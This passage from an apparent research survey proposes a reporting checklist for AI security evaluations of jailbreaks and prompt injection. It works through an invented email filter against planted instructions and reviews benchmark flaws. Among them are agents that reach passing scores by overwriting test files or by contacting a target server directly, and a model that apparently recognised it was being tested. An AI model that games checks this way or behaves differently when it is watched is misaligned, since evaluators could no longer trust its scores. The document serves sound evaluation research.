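The right choice of hazards also depends on the user. Maple and colleagues object that FAR.AI's domains leave out harms such as hate and self-harm, which matter for an ordinary chatbot. Timm and colleagues had already argued that developers have worked hardest on weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that fails there is probably weak elsewhere. That argument applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed, but it gives no reason to think that Claude Fable 5, which passed, also handles self-harm well.

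Neither benchmark measures utility. Claude Fable 5's provider blocked every one of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model could answer, and a filter that strict might also block a chemistry student's harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of similar harmless requests that a model answers. The index gives refusals more weight, so a buyer would still want to see the two rates separately.

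### What each benchmark would have to change

For version 1.1, MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels, a new evaluator and wider coverage of attacks. It has postponed closed models to later versions. MLCommons should work on the evaluator first, since adding attacks and systems won't help much while false alarms could account for the average gap. It should then report each system's result under its worst attack, with a margin of error, next to the average. A larger set of plain requests would take little extra work, because each needs only one response per system.

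FAR.AI would have to add an adaptive attacker with a fixed budget, at least for models that withstand the static variants. Otherwise the strongest systems will all score zero. It should also publish the highest success rate that any variant reached on each model, so that readers can tell a model where that rate was 70% from one where it was 2%. To check its judge on those models, it could have people label the responses that came closest to success.

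MLCommons and FAR.AI could connect their benchmarks by both testing a few open-weight systems, such as GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and keeping identical copies for later rounds. They could start with MLCommons' indiscriminate-weapons requests and FAR.AI's chemical, biological and nuclear ones, which overlap in subject. If each team also ran its judge on the other's saved responses, they could work out how much of a disagreement like the one over DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from the attacks and how much from the judge.

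## What should a reporting checklist for AI security ask?

Readers can check the results from MLCommons and FAR.AI closely because both organisations published their judges' error rates and their rules for counting successes. Most papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection report much less. A checklist would prompt authors to include this information every time. Researchers and companies have already written checklists for similar kinds of test, and one for AI security can borrow most of its items from them.

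### Checklists that look for faults in a test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist for papers on defences against adversarial images. They included each item because it would have revealed the faults in several broken defences they knew of. The 25 main items fall into three groups: flaws that can invalidate any claim of robustness, pitfalls that apply to many defences, and checks for special cases.

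A checklist should ask for facts, such as the threat model, the accuracy without an attack and the attack's settings, and for the results of small experiments. In one experiment, testers raise the limit on how much an attack can change the image. The attack should succeed more often as the limit rises, and it should always succeed with no limit, since it can swap in a picture of something else. If it doesn't, the attack software probably has a bug. Testers should also double the number of steps an attack takes and see whether its success rate rises.

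Carlini's team warned that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. The first item is not to follow the list mindlessly. The warning makes sense for items that call for experiments, because each experiment suits some defences and not others. It applies less to items that ask for facts, such as how many attempts the attacker had, which a reader needs to know whatever the defence is.

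Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 43-item checklist for AI agent benchmarks. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity when passing the automatic check means that the agent completed the task. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

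| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing counts as handling them correctly | An agent that returns nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the benchmark's test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | About 31 points too high |
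| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked language-model judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

The agent that returned nothing scored higher on τ-bench than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. These benchmarks measure ability, but the same faults would distort a security test, sometimes in the opposite direction. Broken websites lowered scores on OSWorld but could make a defence look better in a prompt-injection test.

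### Checklists that ask for facts

AI companies often publish a report on a new model's dangerous abilities when they release it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how these reports cover chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a full-credit version. For example, the minimum for test size is to state the number of questions the model answered. For full credit, a company that used only some of the questions must also give the original number and explain how it chose them. A report gets no credit for information that it only cites from another paper.

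STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could get full marks for describing a badly designed test, as long as readers could see what was wrong with it.

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward. They mean tests of what a model can do as a hacker. Tests of attacks on AI systems need larger changes:

| STREAM criterion | What a security paper needs |
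|---|---|
| Scores that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent | The attacker and budget that the defence withstood |
| Safeguards active during the test | The full configuration of the safeguards, since they are what the test is about |
| Methods for drawing out the model's best performance | The attacks, who designed them, what those people knew and how many attempts they had |
| Human performance on the same questions | The same system without the defence, and its performance on ordinary tasks |
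| An example question and answer | An example attack, with dangerous details removed |

The first change matters most. In an example from STREAM, a company decides in advance that a score below 60% on an easy laboratory test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill. That is reasonable, because a model that fails easy questions will probably fail hard ones. A low attack success rate isn't strong evidence of security, because the attacks may have been weak.

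An AI security checklist could adopt one STREAM rule almost unchanged. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. A team with an unpublished jailbreak could do the same.

OpenAI's May 2026 list is more relevant to security because it covers tests of safeguards. It has six entries: the claim, the test's content, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the result, and the validity checks. The budget includes the expected cost of one success if the attacker can keep trying. The validity checks cover shortcuts, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance by the model.

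OpenAI also wants evaluators to look for signs that a model has detected it is being tested. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, it found at least moderate signs of this in 52% of samples, compared with none in the control condition. The model still answered correctly. In a prompt-injection test, however, a model that detects the test might ignore a planted instruction that it would follow in real use, making the attack success rate too low. OpenAI's six entries omit margins of error and performance on ordinary tasks.

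A checklist can also be a short card. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, then designed a card that links each of a model's scores to its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The card also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They used public documents to fill in cards for three models. For OLMo 2, they found only a single safety score, averaged over six datasets. For Qwen3-4B-Base they found no safety results, and for Gemini Flash 2.0 they found a mention of a safety review but none of its findings.

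The cards make such gaps obvious, since an empty box is harder to overlook than a missing paragraph. They have no boxes for the attacker, the number of attempts or the margin of error, so a security version would need to add them. Dhar's team acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the cards are useful in practice.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) includes 37 checklist items for people who design safety benchmarks. Its review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. An item such as "discuss uncertainty" would therefore change little, and a better one would require designers to quantify their uncertainty.

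One of their items suits security less well. Yu's team wants designers to weight failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests in one benchmark, and such requests made up 0.14% of a large sample of real conversations. Multiplying the 4.9% it didn't refuse by 0.14% gives a calibrated frequency of about 7 in 100,000 requests, which estimates how often ordinary use produces hateful content. But an attacker chooses what to send, so a request that always works is a serious weakness even if ordinary users rarely send it.

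### Official guidance mostly leaves out attacks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The voluntary guide covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. It applies only to automated benchmarks of language models and agents, so it would not cover a competition between human attackers. NIST took comments until the end of March and expects to write guides for other kinds of evaluation.

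One of these, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared in draft on 24 November. It concerns uplift, the extent to which access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task, which is again a question about ability. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", NIST's current term for AI.)

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union also agreed on a guide in July, NAAIMES (2026), which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. The guide explicitly excludes red-teaming and other tests of safeguards. It excludes agent evaluations too, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for those.

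Authors can take their vocabulary from official work that does deal with attacks. In November, NIST (2026) announced Maia Hamin's draft of a new edition of its terminology report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which focuses on attacks on agents. The draft, open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. If authors described their threat models in these terms, readers could at least tell when two papers assumed the same attacker.

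### Seventeen items for a security paper

The table below combines the six lists by Carlini et al., Zhu et al., McCaslin et al., Dhar et al., Yu et al. and OpenAI. Items marked "common" appear in some form in at least two of the lists, and items marked "one list" appear in only one. Items marked "new" appear in none of them and are based on problems that other researchers have found in published results.

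| Item | Reason | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim and threat model** | | | |
| 1. The claim, and a result that would refute it | Without this, authors can reinterpret any result as a success | OpenAI; McCaslin and colleagues | Common |
| 2. The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources | A defence can stop one attacker and fail against another | Carlini and colleagues; McCaslin and colleagues | Common |
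| 3. The ordinary tasks and attack cases: how many, where they came from, and an example | The choice of tasks can favour a defence | McCaslin and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Common |
| **System under test** | | | |
| 4. Model version, provider, settings, system prompt and test dates | Versions sold under one name can differ greatly | McCaslin and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Common |
| 5. Agent harness, tools, permissions and active safeguards | These limit what an attacker can make the system do | OpenAI; McCaslin and colleagues | Common |
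| **Attacks and budget** | | | |
| 6. Each attack, its settings, and whether the testers adapted it to the defence | Fixed attacks miss many weaknesses | Carlini and colleagues; OpenAI | Common |
| 7. Attempts per goal, cost and working time, with success rates at several budgets | Extra attempts can only raise the rate | OpenAI; Carlini and colleagues | Common |
| 8. The success rate of the same attacks without the defence | If the attacks fail there too, the test reveals nothing about the defence | Carlini and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Common |
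| 9. How many versions of the defence the team tried, and on which cases | Publishing the best of many versions inflates the result | Singh and colleagues, on Chatbot Arena | New |
| **Scoring and uncertainty** | | | |
| 10. The rule for success, and the judge's version, instructions and inputs | One judge can give very different rates for the same responses | McCaslin and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Common |
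| 11. The judge's missed successes and false alarms, separately for each system | Unequal errors can create a difference between equal systems | Chouldechova and colleagues | New |
| 12. Ordinary tasks completed with and without the defence, and harmless content blocked | A defence that blocks everything stops every attack | Carlini and colleagues | One list |
| 13. Failed runs, refusals, broken tasks and signs that the model recognised the test | Each can look like a successful defence | OpenAI; Zhu and colleagues | Common |
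| 14. Counts and margins of error, for each kind of attack goal | A small test can give a low rate by chance, and an average can hide a dangerous case | McCaslin and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Common |
| **Release and limits** | | | |
| 15. What the team has released, and who outside it has checked the rest | Other people can find attacks that the authors missed | Carlini and colleagues; McCaslin and colleagues | Common |
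| 16. Attacks, languages and uses that the test left out | Readers tend to extend a result beyond the test | Yu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Common |
| 17. A contact for new attacks, and a dated record of the strongest so far | A later attack can make the published rate obsolete | Dhar and colleagues, for the contact | One list |

Only the oldest of the six checklists includes performance on ordinary tasks. The other five mainly cover tests of models and benchmarks, where there is no added defence that might reduce that performance. A security checklist adapted from one of these could therefore omit how a defence affects ordinary tasks, which a buyer needs to know.

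Several lists cover checks of the judge against people, but require only a single figure for agreement. Item 11 calls for a figure for each system, because two judges with the same overall agreement can be biased toward different systems. This takes more labelling, since people must label responses from every system. If the judge is a program that checks, for example, whether an email left the outbox, a small labelled sample may be enough.

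Readers can't verify the answer to item 9 from the paper, so they have to trust the authors. The item is still worth including because papers normally don't mention ten discarded versions, and a false answer to a direct question would be a clear misstatement.

For item 15, Carlini and colleagues explain why describing a method is a poor substitute for releasing its code. When three researchers broke a group of published image defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Language-model defences may be easier to rebuild now that AI agents can turn papers into code, but the original code is still the only certain reference.

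### The checklist filled in for an invented defence

Suppose a team has built Gatehouse, a filter that reads incoming emails before an AI assistant sees them and removes any that seem to contain planted instructions. Its completed checklist might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Gatehouse at least halves the success rate of an adaptive attack and costs no more than 10 points on ordinary tasks. A smaller reduction or a larger cost would refute this. |
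| 2. Threat model | An outsider can send emails to the user and wants the assistant to forward a private message. The outsider has read the paper but cannot see the filter's internal scores. |
| 3. Tasks | 100 ordinary tasks, 200 cases for the fixed attack and 40 for the adaptive one, all written by the team. The appendix has an example of each. |
| 4. Model | One dated model version from its developer's own service, at temperature 0, tested on 1–9 September 2026. The appendix has the system prompt. |
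| 5. Agent and safeguards | The assistant can read, search and send email without asking for confirmation. The provider's own filter was on. |
| 6. Attacks | Fixed: 200 different published texts, one per case. Adaptive: a language model rewrites each text after learning whether it worked. |
| 7. Budget | Fixed: one attempt. Adaptive: up to 10 attempts per case, at about $0.40 per case. It had succeeded in 3 cases after two attempts, 5 after five and 6 after ten. |
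| 8. No defence | Fixed: 84 of 200 (42%). Adaptive: 31 of 40 (78%). |
| 9. Versions tried | Eleven, compared on 60 other cases. |
| 10. Success rule | A program, version 1.2, checks whether the private message left the outbox. |
| 11. Judge errors | People checked 60 runs with the filter and 60 without. They found one missed success, without the filter, and no false alarms. |
| 12. Ordinary tasks | 81 of 100 completed without the filter and 74 with it. The filter blocked 12 of 300 harmless emails. |
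| 13. Invalid runs | Six of 206 runs with the fixed attack lost their connection and do not count. Nobody checked whether the model recognised the test. |
| 14. Results | Fixed: 0 of 200, with an upper bound of 1.5%. Adaptive: 6 of 40 (15%), with a 95% interval of about 6% to 30%. All cases had the same kind of goal. |
| 15. Release | The filter, code and logs are public. A government institute has the six successful texts and confirms that they work. |
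| 16. Limits | English emails only, no attachments, one model and no human attackers. |
| 17. Corrections | The project page gives a contact and lists the strongest attack so far: 15%, on 9 September 2026. |

The entries support a more modest conclusion than the 0% attack success rate that this paper's abstract could truthfully report. Gatehouse meets its claim, since even the top of the 6% to 30% interval is below half of 78%, and ordinary performance fell by 7 points. But an attacker who could revise the email still succeeded in 6 of 40 cases. The entries also show that the team hasn't tested against skilled human attackers, which matters to readers who expect to face them.

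A later team could also use the entries to plan a comparison. The team would need to either give its own adaptive attack ten attempts per case or compare its result after five attempts with Gatehouse's 5 of 40.

### What no successes in 200 attempts means

The upper bound in item 14 comes from the formula behind FAR.AI's bound for 1,000 failed variants, with 200 failed attempts instead:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

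p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate, which here is also 1.5% (3 ÷ 200).

The bound applies only to the kind of attack tested. For Gatehouse, it covers published texts sent once each, so the adaptive attack's 15% success rate doesn't contradict it, despite being ten times higher. The bound is also for a single attempt, and an attacker who can try repeatedly could do better.

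The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team had sent 20 texts ten times each, and each text either always worked or never did, the repetitions would add no information. The sample size would then be 20 instead of 200, and the bound would rise to about 14%. Real tests usually fall between this case and full independence, because cases share tasks, wording or goals. NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that in many cases estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Authors who don't want to fit such a model can still report how many different texts, tasks and goals they used.

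Running more random tests is an inefficient way to rule out rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it much sooner. Once a fixed attack has failed 200 times, a team would usually learn more from improving the attack than from running it another 200 times.

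### Required and optional items

A paper can satisfy sixteen of the seventeen items and still be impossible to interpret if it leaves out the number of attempts. Adding up the items is therefore a bad way to grade papers, although both Zhu and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues assign points to each item. A better checklist would require the facts readers need to interpret the attack success rate correctly, and treat the rest as optional or conditional.

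Nine items seem essential for any paper that proposes a defence: the claim (1), threat model (2), model version (4), attacks (6), budget (7), result without the defence (8), success rule (10), ordinary performance (12), and counts with margins (14). A paper that only presents a new attack could skip item 12, and also item 8 if it tests no defence. Item 5 should be compulsory for agents and for products with built-in safeguards, and item 11 wherever a person or a language model acts as judge. The remaining six are valuable, but a reader can interpret the rate without them. Authors should be able to answer "not applicable" or "we did not check" to any item, with a reason. If admitting a gap led to rejection, authors would have an incentive to write something vague instead.

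Some requirements depend on a team's resources. Yu and colleagues mark each of their items as low, medium or high effort, and reserve "high" for work such as consulting affected communities. In the security list, most of the essential items need only a sentence or two about work the team has already done. Items 8 and 12 need extra runs, and item 11 needs people's time. A small academic group could reasonably use a smaller sample for these three items, but a company that sells the defence has less justification for doing so.

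Yu's team also tried out its 37 items on AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The benchmark met 7 items fully and 15 partly, and missed the other 15. It has gaps, such as the lack of margins of error, but if a careful project falls short on most items, the checklist may also require too much at once. Researchers faced with 37 questions are likely to give many of them little thought. With nine essential questions, reviewers could check the answers against the paper, and teams could still use the optional items. A short list catches fewer unusual faults, so the 2019 list of experiments is still useful for finding them when designing a test.

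Broadly worded questions also make it easy for authors to give empty answers. McCaslin and colleagues replaced questions such as whether a report describes how a test was developed with narrower ones, such as whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key. "Did you use adaptive attacks?" is also too broad, because a team could answer yes after changing one word of an old prompt. Under item 6, authors instead report the attacks and their settings.

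### A version that software can read

Authors could submit the answers as a table in an appendix, but software can search and compare them only if they also come in a fixed format. Yu and colleagues provide their checklist as a spreadsheet and a plain-text file. Dhar and colleagues suggest placing a card in a file called evalcard.md at the top of a project's code repository, where both people and programs can find it. Part of the record for Gatehouse might read:

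```
defence: gatehouse-11
attack_type: adaptive
attempts_per_case: 10
cases: 40
successes: 6
successes_without_defence: 31
judge: outbox-check-1.2
ordinary_tasks_completed: 74/100
```

A harness could fill in most of these fields from its logs, which would save work and prevent copying errors. Every Eval Ever's common format already has fields for the model, settings and scores, so a security extension could add the attacker, the budget and the result with no defence in place. Each attack needs its own record, or a program might combine the 0 of 200 with the 6 of 40 and report a meaningless 2.5%.

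A journal or leaderboard could automatically reject a record that gives the number of successes but not the number of attempts. It could also recalculate the rates and margins and flag any that differ from those in the paper. The threat model and the limits need written explanations as well as fields, because a program can confirm that a team has described its attacker, but only a person can judge whether anyone like that would attack the system.

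## Do reporting checklists improve research?

A checklist could lead authors to describe their work more fully, make results easier for other teams to reproduce, and make published conclusions right more often. Each can happen without the others. For example, a checklist might prompt the team behind Gatehouse, the invented email filter, to state that its attacker had ten attempts per case. Another team still couldn't reproduce the result unless the code ran on its computers. Even if it did, a bug in the program that checks the outbox would give both teams the same wrong attack success rate.

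Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields and is about whether reporting becomes more complete, which researchers can measure by reading papers or forms. Testing whether results can be reproduced takes far more work, and checking a conclusion can mean doing the research again.

### What authors report

CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, dates from 1996. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed its effects in 2012 for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. They combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, and a journal that endorses a checklist may also have stricter editors. The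 review therefore provides tentative evidence that CONSORT leads to fuller reporting, but it did not test whether the trials' conclusions were more accurate.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, started a reproducibility programme in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy on submitting code, a challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors completed at submission. Because the three ran together, nobody can credit a later improvement to the checklist alone.

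The programme did show how far authors' answers can differ from what reviewers find. Authors claimed to provide code with 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked (cited in Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023, *Reproducibility in NLP*). A much higher share of final papers, 74.4%, linked to code, but these were only the accepted papers, and their authors had had more time to prepare their code.

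Magnusson and colleagues then analysed 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to whether their paper reported each item, such as the number of parameters in a model. They didn't have to include the information in the paper.

To estimate the checklist's effect, the team compared these answers with an earlier hand count of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of the ten items that appeared in both were more common afterwards. But people had read the older papers to check them, while the newer figures rely on what authors claimed. If claims about code were as unreliable here as at NeurIPS, the 45.9% of submissions that reported a link to code would shrink to

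45.9% × 27.7 ÷ 38.8 ≈ 32.8%

The same correction would turn an apparent rise from 60% to 80% into a fall from 60% to 57%. Claims about code may be less reliable than most, since some authors answered "yes" when they only planned to release it. Still, the comparison is weak evidence of fuller reporting. The answers also changed little from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

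Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, except for the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item, which did worse than average at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" throughout just to get through the form. The general trend doesn't show that the checklist improved any paper, because careful authors may both report more and do better research. Reviewers rated submissions with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but these ratings were impressions and not based on a rerun.

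Public reports of AI evaluations still omit a great deal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, using software to combine each result with information about the model and the benchmark.

| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature | At least one missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
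| Documentation of the benchmark | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields filled in |
| Results from more than one party | Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
| Agreement where several organisations reported the same metric | Scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases |

Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports had 0.0% of the reproducibility fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' reports. These results come from the Every Eval Ever database, which has trouble extracting settings from papers, so some of the missing information may be in a paper's appendix. The study also didn't compare authors who used a checklist with authors who didn't, so it shows how much information a checklist would have to add but not whether using one would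 get that information reported.

### Code that other people can run

Security conferences rely more on artifact review, which resembles a checklist with verified answers. A committee of volunteers examines the code and data behind a paper (its artifacts) and awards separate badges for available artifacts, working code, and results that the committee reproduced.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to rerun the experiments in machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. They found 744 such papers from 2013 to 2022, of which 298 (40%) provided code. They spent up to an hour getting each program to run and up to ten hours training its model. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

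Of the 298 programs, 56% did not run. Only 20% ran and gave the published result, equivalent to about 8% of the 744 papers. Most of the rest lacked parameters, files or usable output.

These figures measure how easily the work can be reproduced. Old code often stops working when the software it depends on changes, so the figures don't show that 92% of the papers were wrong. The team also did not check the programs for errors in method, so the other 8% were not necessarily right.

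USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, introduced artifact review in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues compared code sharing before and after that year and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). The test was weak because it covered all four conferences, and the other three had no review committee during the study period. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites the study as evidence that committees did not improve the availability of code or how well it worked, but the test covered only availability. Olszewski's team noticed that programs reviewed at USENIX Security ran successfully more often than others, though there were too few to test the difference.

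A better-designed follow-up study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), collected 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023. Two of the conferences it covered had introduced artifact review in 2017 and two had not.

| Conference | Artifact review | Share of available programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| ACSAC | Since 2017 | 40% |
| Euro S&P | No | 36% |
| AsiaCCS | No | 29% |
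| WiSec | Since 2017 | 20% |

Across all four conferences, the share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Including conferences without review is important for interpreting this trend, because researchers studying only ACSAC might have credited its committee with an improvement that was happening across the field.

At ACSAC, reviewed programs were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than unreviewed ones (95% interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from −18 to 27 points, so the study found no clear difference. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month exchanging comments with authors, who can repair their code along the way, while WiSec's reviewers test what authors submit and report the outcome. Olszewski and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the results differ.

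That is plausible, but authors at both conferences choose whether to submit their code for review. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose that 50 careful teams and 50 less careful ones write programs, and that review has no effect on whether a program runs.

| | Submitted for review | Not submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Careful teams | 40 programs, 24 run | 10 programs, 6 run |
| Other teams | 10 programs, 2 run | 40 programs, 8 run |
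| Total | 26 of 50 run (52%) | 14 of 50 run (28%) |

In each row, the share of programs that run is the same with and without review, at 60% for careful teams and 20% for the others. Overall, the share is still 24 percentage points higher for reviewed programs, because most of them come from careful teams. To separate the two explanations at ACSAC, a researcher could run each program as first submitted and again after the month of comments.

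### Artifact review since 2023

More security conferences now review artifacts, and some review many more than before. The website secartifacts lists 38 evaluated artifacts for the NDSS conference in 2024, 26 of which earned the badge for reproduced results, and 114 for 2026, 70 of which earned it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had no artifact review committee when Olszewski's team did its first study, but it now has one and strongly encourages authors to take part.

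USENIX Security went further by introducing an open-science policy in 2025. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires authors to make their artifacts available when they submit, so that reviewers can use them in judging the paper. Authors who can't share something must explain why, and acceptable reasons include licensing restrictions and the risk that somebody could misuse an attack. If the reviewers reject the explanation, the authors must provide the artifacts or lose their place at the conference. Only the availability check is compulsory, however, and authors still decide whether the committee tests that the code works and reproduces the results.

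It's unclear how much such policies increase sharing. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, used software to find links to artifacts in nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily, but recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with further increases. They did coincide with a move to more stable hosting services, which should reduce the number of dead links.

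Passing review doesn't keep code usable either. Ballon (2026) reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that Jelena Mirkovic, Sam Liang and David Balenson tested 97 artifacts that had earned a badge for reproduced results. They worked without the authors' help and generally stopped after an hour. About 12% of the artifacts were missing or lacked essential parts, and another 23 needed special hardware or software. Of the remaining 62 artifacts, 43 ran within the hour, but only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts stopped working within four months of their review.

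This matters for cumulative progress because a later team usually wants to change an experiment as well as repeat it, for example by running a new attack against Gatehouse. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson argue that artifact review has increased the availability and quality of code but has not yet led teams to build on each other's work. They propose that other researchers maintain and adapt published code, as open-source programmers do, while the original version stays available for reference.

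### CVE-Bench, before and after a checklist

There is much less evidence that checklists make conclusions more accurate. The clearest example is CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how Zhu, Kellermann and Kang revised the benchmark with the help of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

In some tasks, the agent must make a web application contact a forbidden server. The old scoring program checked only that something had contacted the server. In a pilot run, which the checklist recommends for finding shortcuts, an agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a task that seemed too hard for it. The agent had contacted the server directly instead of attacking the application. In the new version, the server accepts traffic only from the application. This change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to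 10%.

A second fault affected nine tasks that involve attacking a database. The old program searched the database's log for a certain command and gave credit even if the command never took effect. Agents must now extract specific data to get credit, and their success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

The two figures are the largest drops, so most agents may have lost less. They are still good evidence that the revision made the scores more accurate, because the old program counted attacks that had not happened as successes. The fixes clearly caused the drops, but whether the checklist led to the fixes is less certain. Yuxuan Zhu was the first author of both the checklist's paper and the CVE-Bench announcement, and the team that repaired the benchmark had also built it. They knew its code well and might have found the faults without the checklist, and they had an interest in showing that their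 checklist was useful. A stronger test would give the checklist to teams that had no part in writing it, and ask similar teams to review the same benchmarks without it.

The items that helped here required an experiment and a stricter scoring program. A checklist that required only a description of the study might not have exposed either fault, since the team could have described its scoring rule accurately without noticing that agents were exploiting it. This is a reason for AI security checklists to keep the items that require new measurements, such as the judge's error rates and the success rate of the same attacks without the defence.

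### Box-ticking, extra work and false assurance

Critics have good evidence that many authors fill in checklists carelessly. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the forms for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. Each form had 23 questions about matters such as data, computing resources and possible harms. In about 6% of the forms, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions. In main-track papers, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were poor, typically because they were very short or empty.

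Some of these explanations may have been adequate, since a short statement such as "we recruited no participants" can be a complete answer. Jinnath and Zhao also criticise the 53% of authors who dismissed possible risks or social effects of their work, though some technical papers may have little to discuss. They recommend a minimum word count, which would eliminate empty answers, but authors could easily pad a bad answer to reach it.

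EMNLP 2025 published the forms, as Magnusson and colleagues had urged conferences to do in order to make authors more accountable. This evidently didn't prevent careless answers, although some authors may not have expected their forms to be published.

The second objection is that checklists create extra work. Reuel and colleagues argue that they are mentally demanding, make teams repeat work they have already done for other documents, and have not been widely popular. They propose collecting information automatically from existing sources instead, and accepting incomplete records. This takes authors less time, but software can only collect what somebody has published. For example, if a team tried eleven versions of its defence and nobody recorded that, the software would miss it.

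A completed form or a badge can also create false assurance. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that a badge for working code confirms that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. Authors could submit a working program and report numbers from a different run that happened to give better results. The badge for reproduced results does not guarantee that the public version still works, either. In their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues could not run about a quarter of the artifacts with that badge. One paper had all three badges even though its public files produced only supplementary figures.

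Having someone check the forms can address much of this criticism. At NeurIPS, such a check lowered the figure for code by 11 points. USENIX Security's reviewers can reject a weak excuse for withholding artifacts, which gives authors a reason to write a proper one. But reviewers have little time, which is another reason to keep the list of essential items short.

Before accepting a form, a submission system could automatically detect the kind of contradictions that Jinnath and Zhao found. Language models may help with harder checks. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes such tools and tests them on the papers from Olszewski's first study, which took people more than eight years of combined work to assess. The tools could help a committee decide where to look first, but authors might learn to write instructions that satisfy the software.

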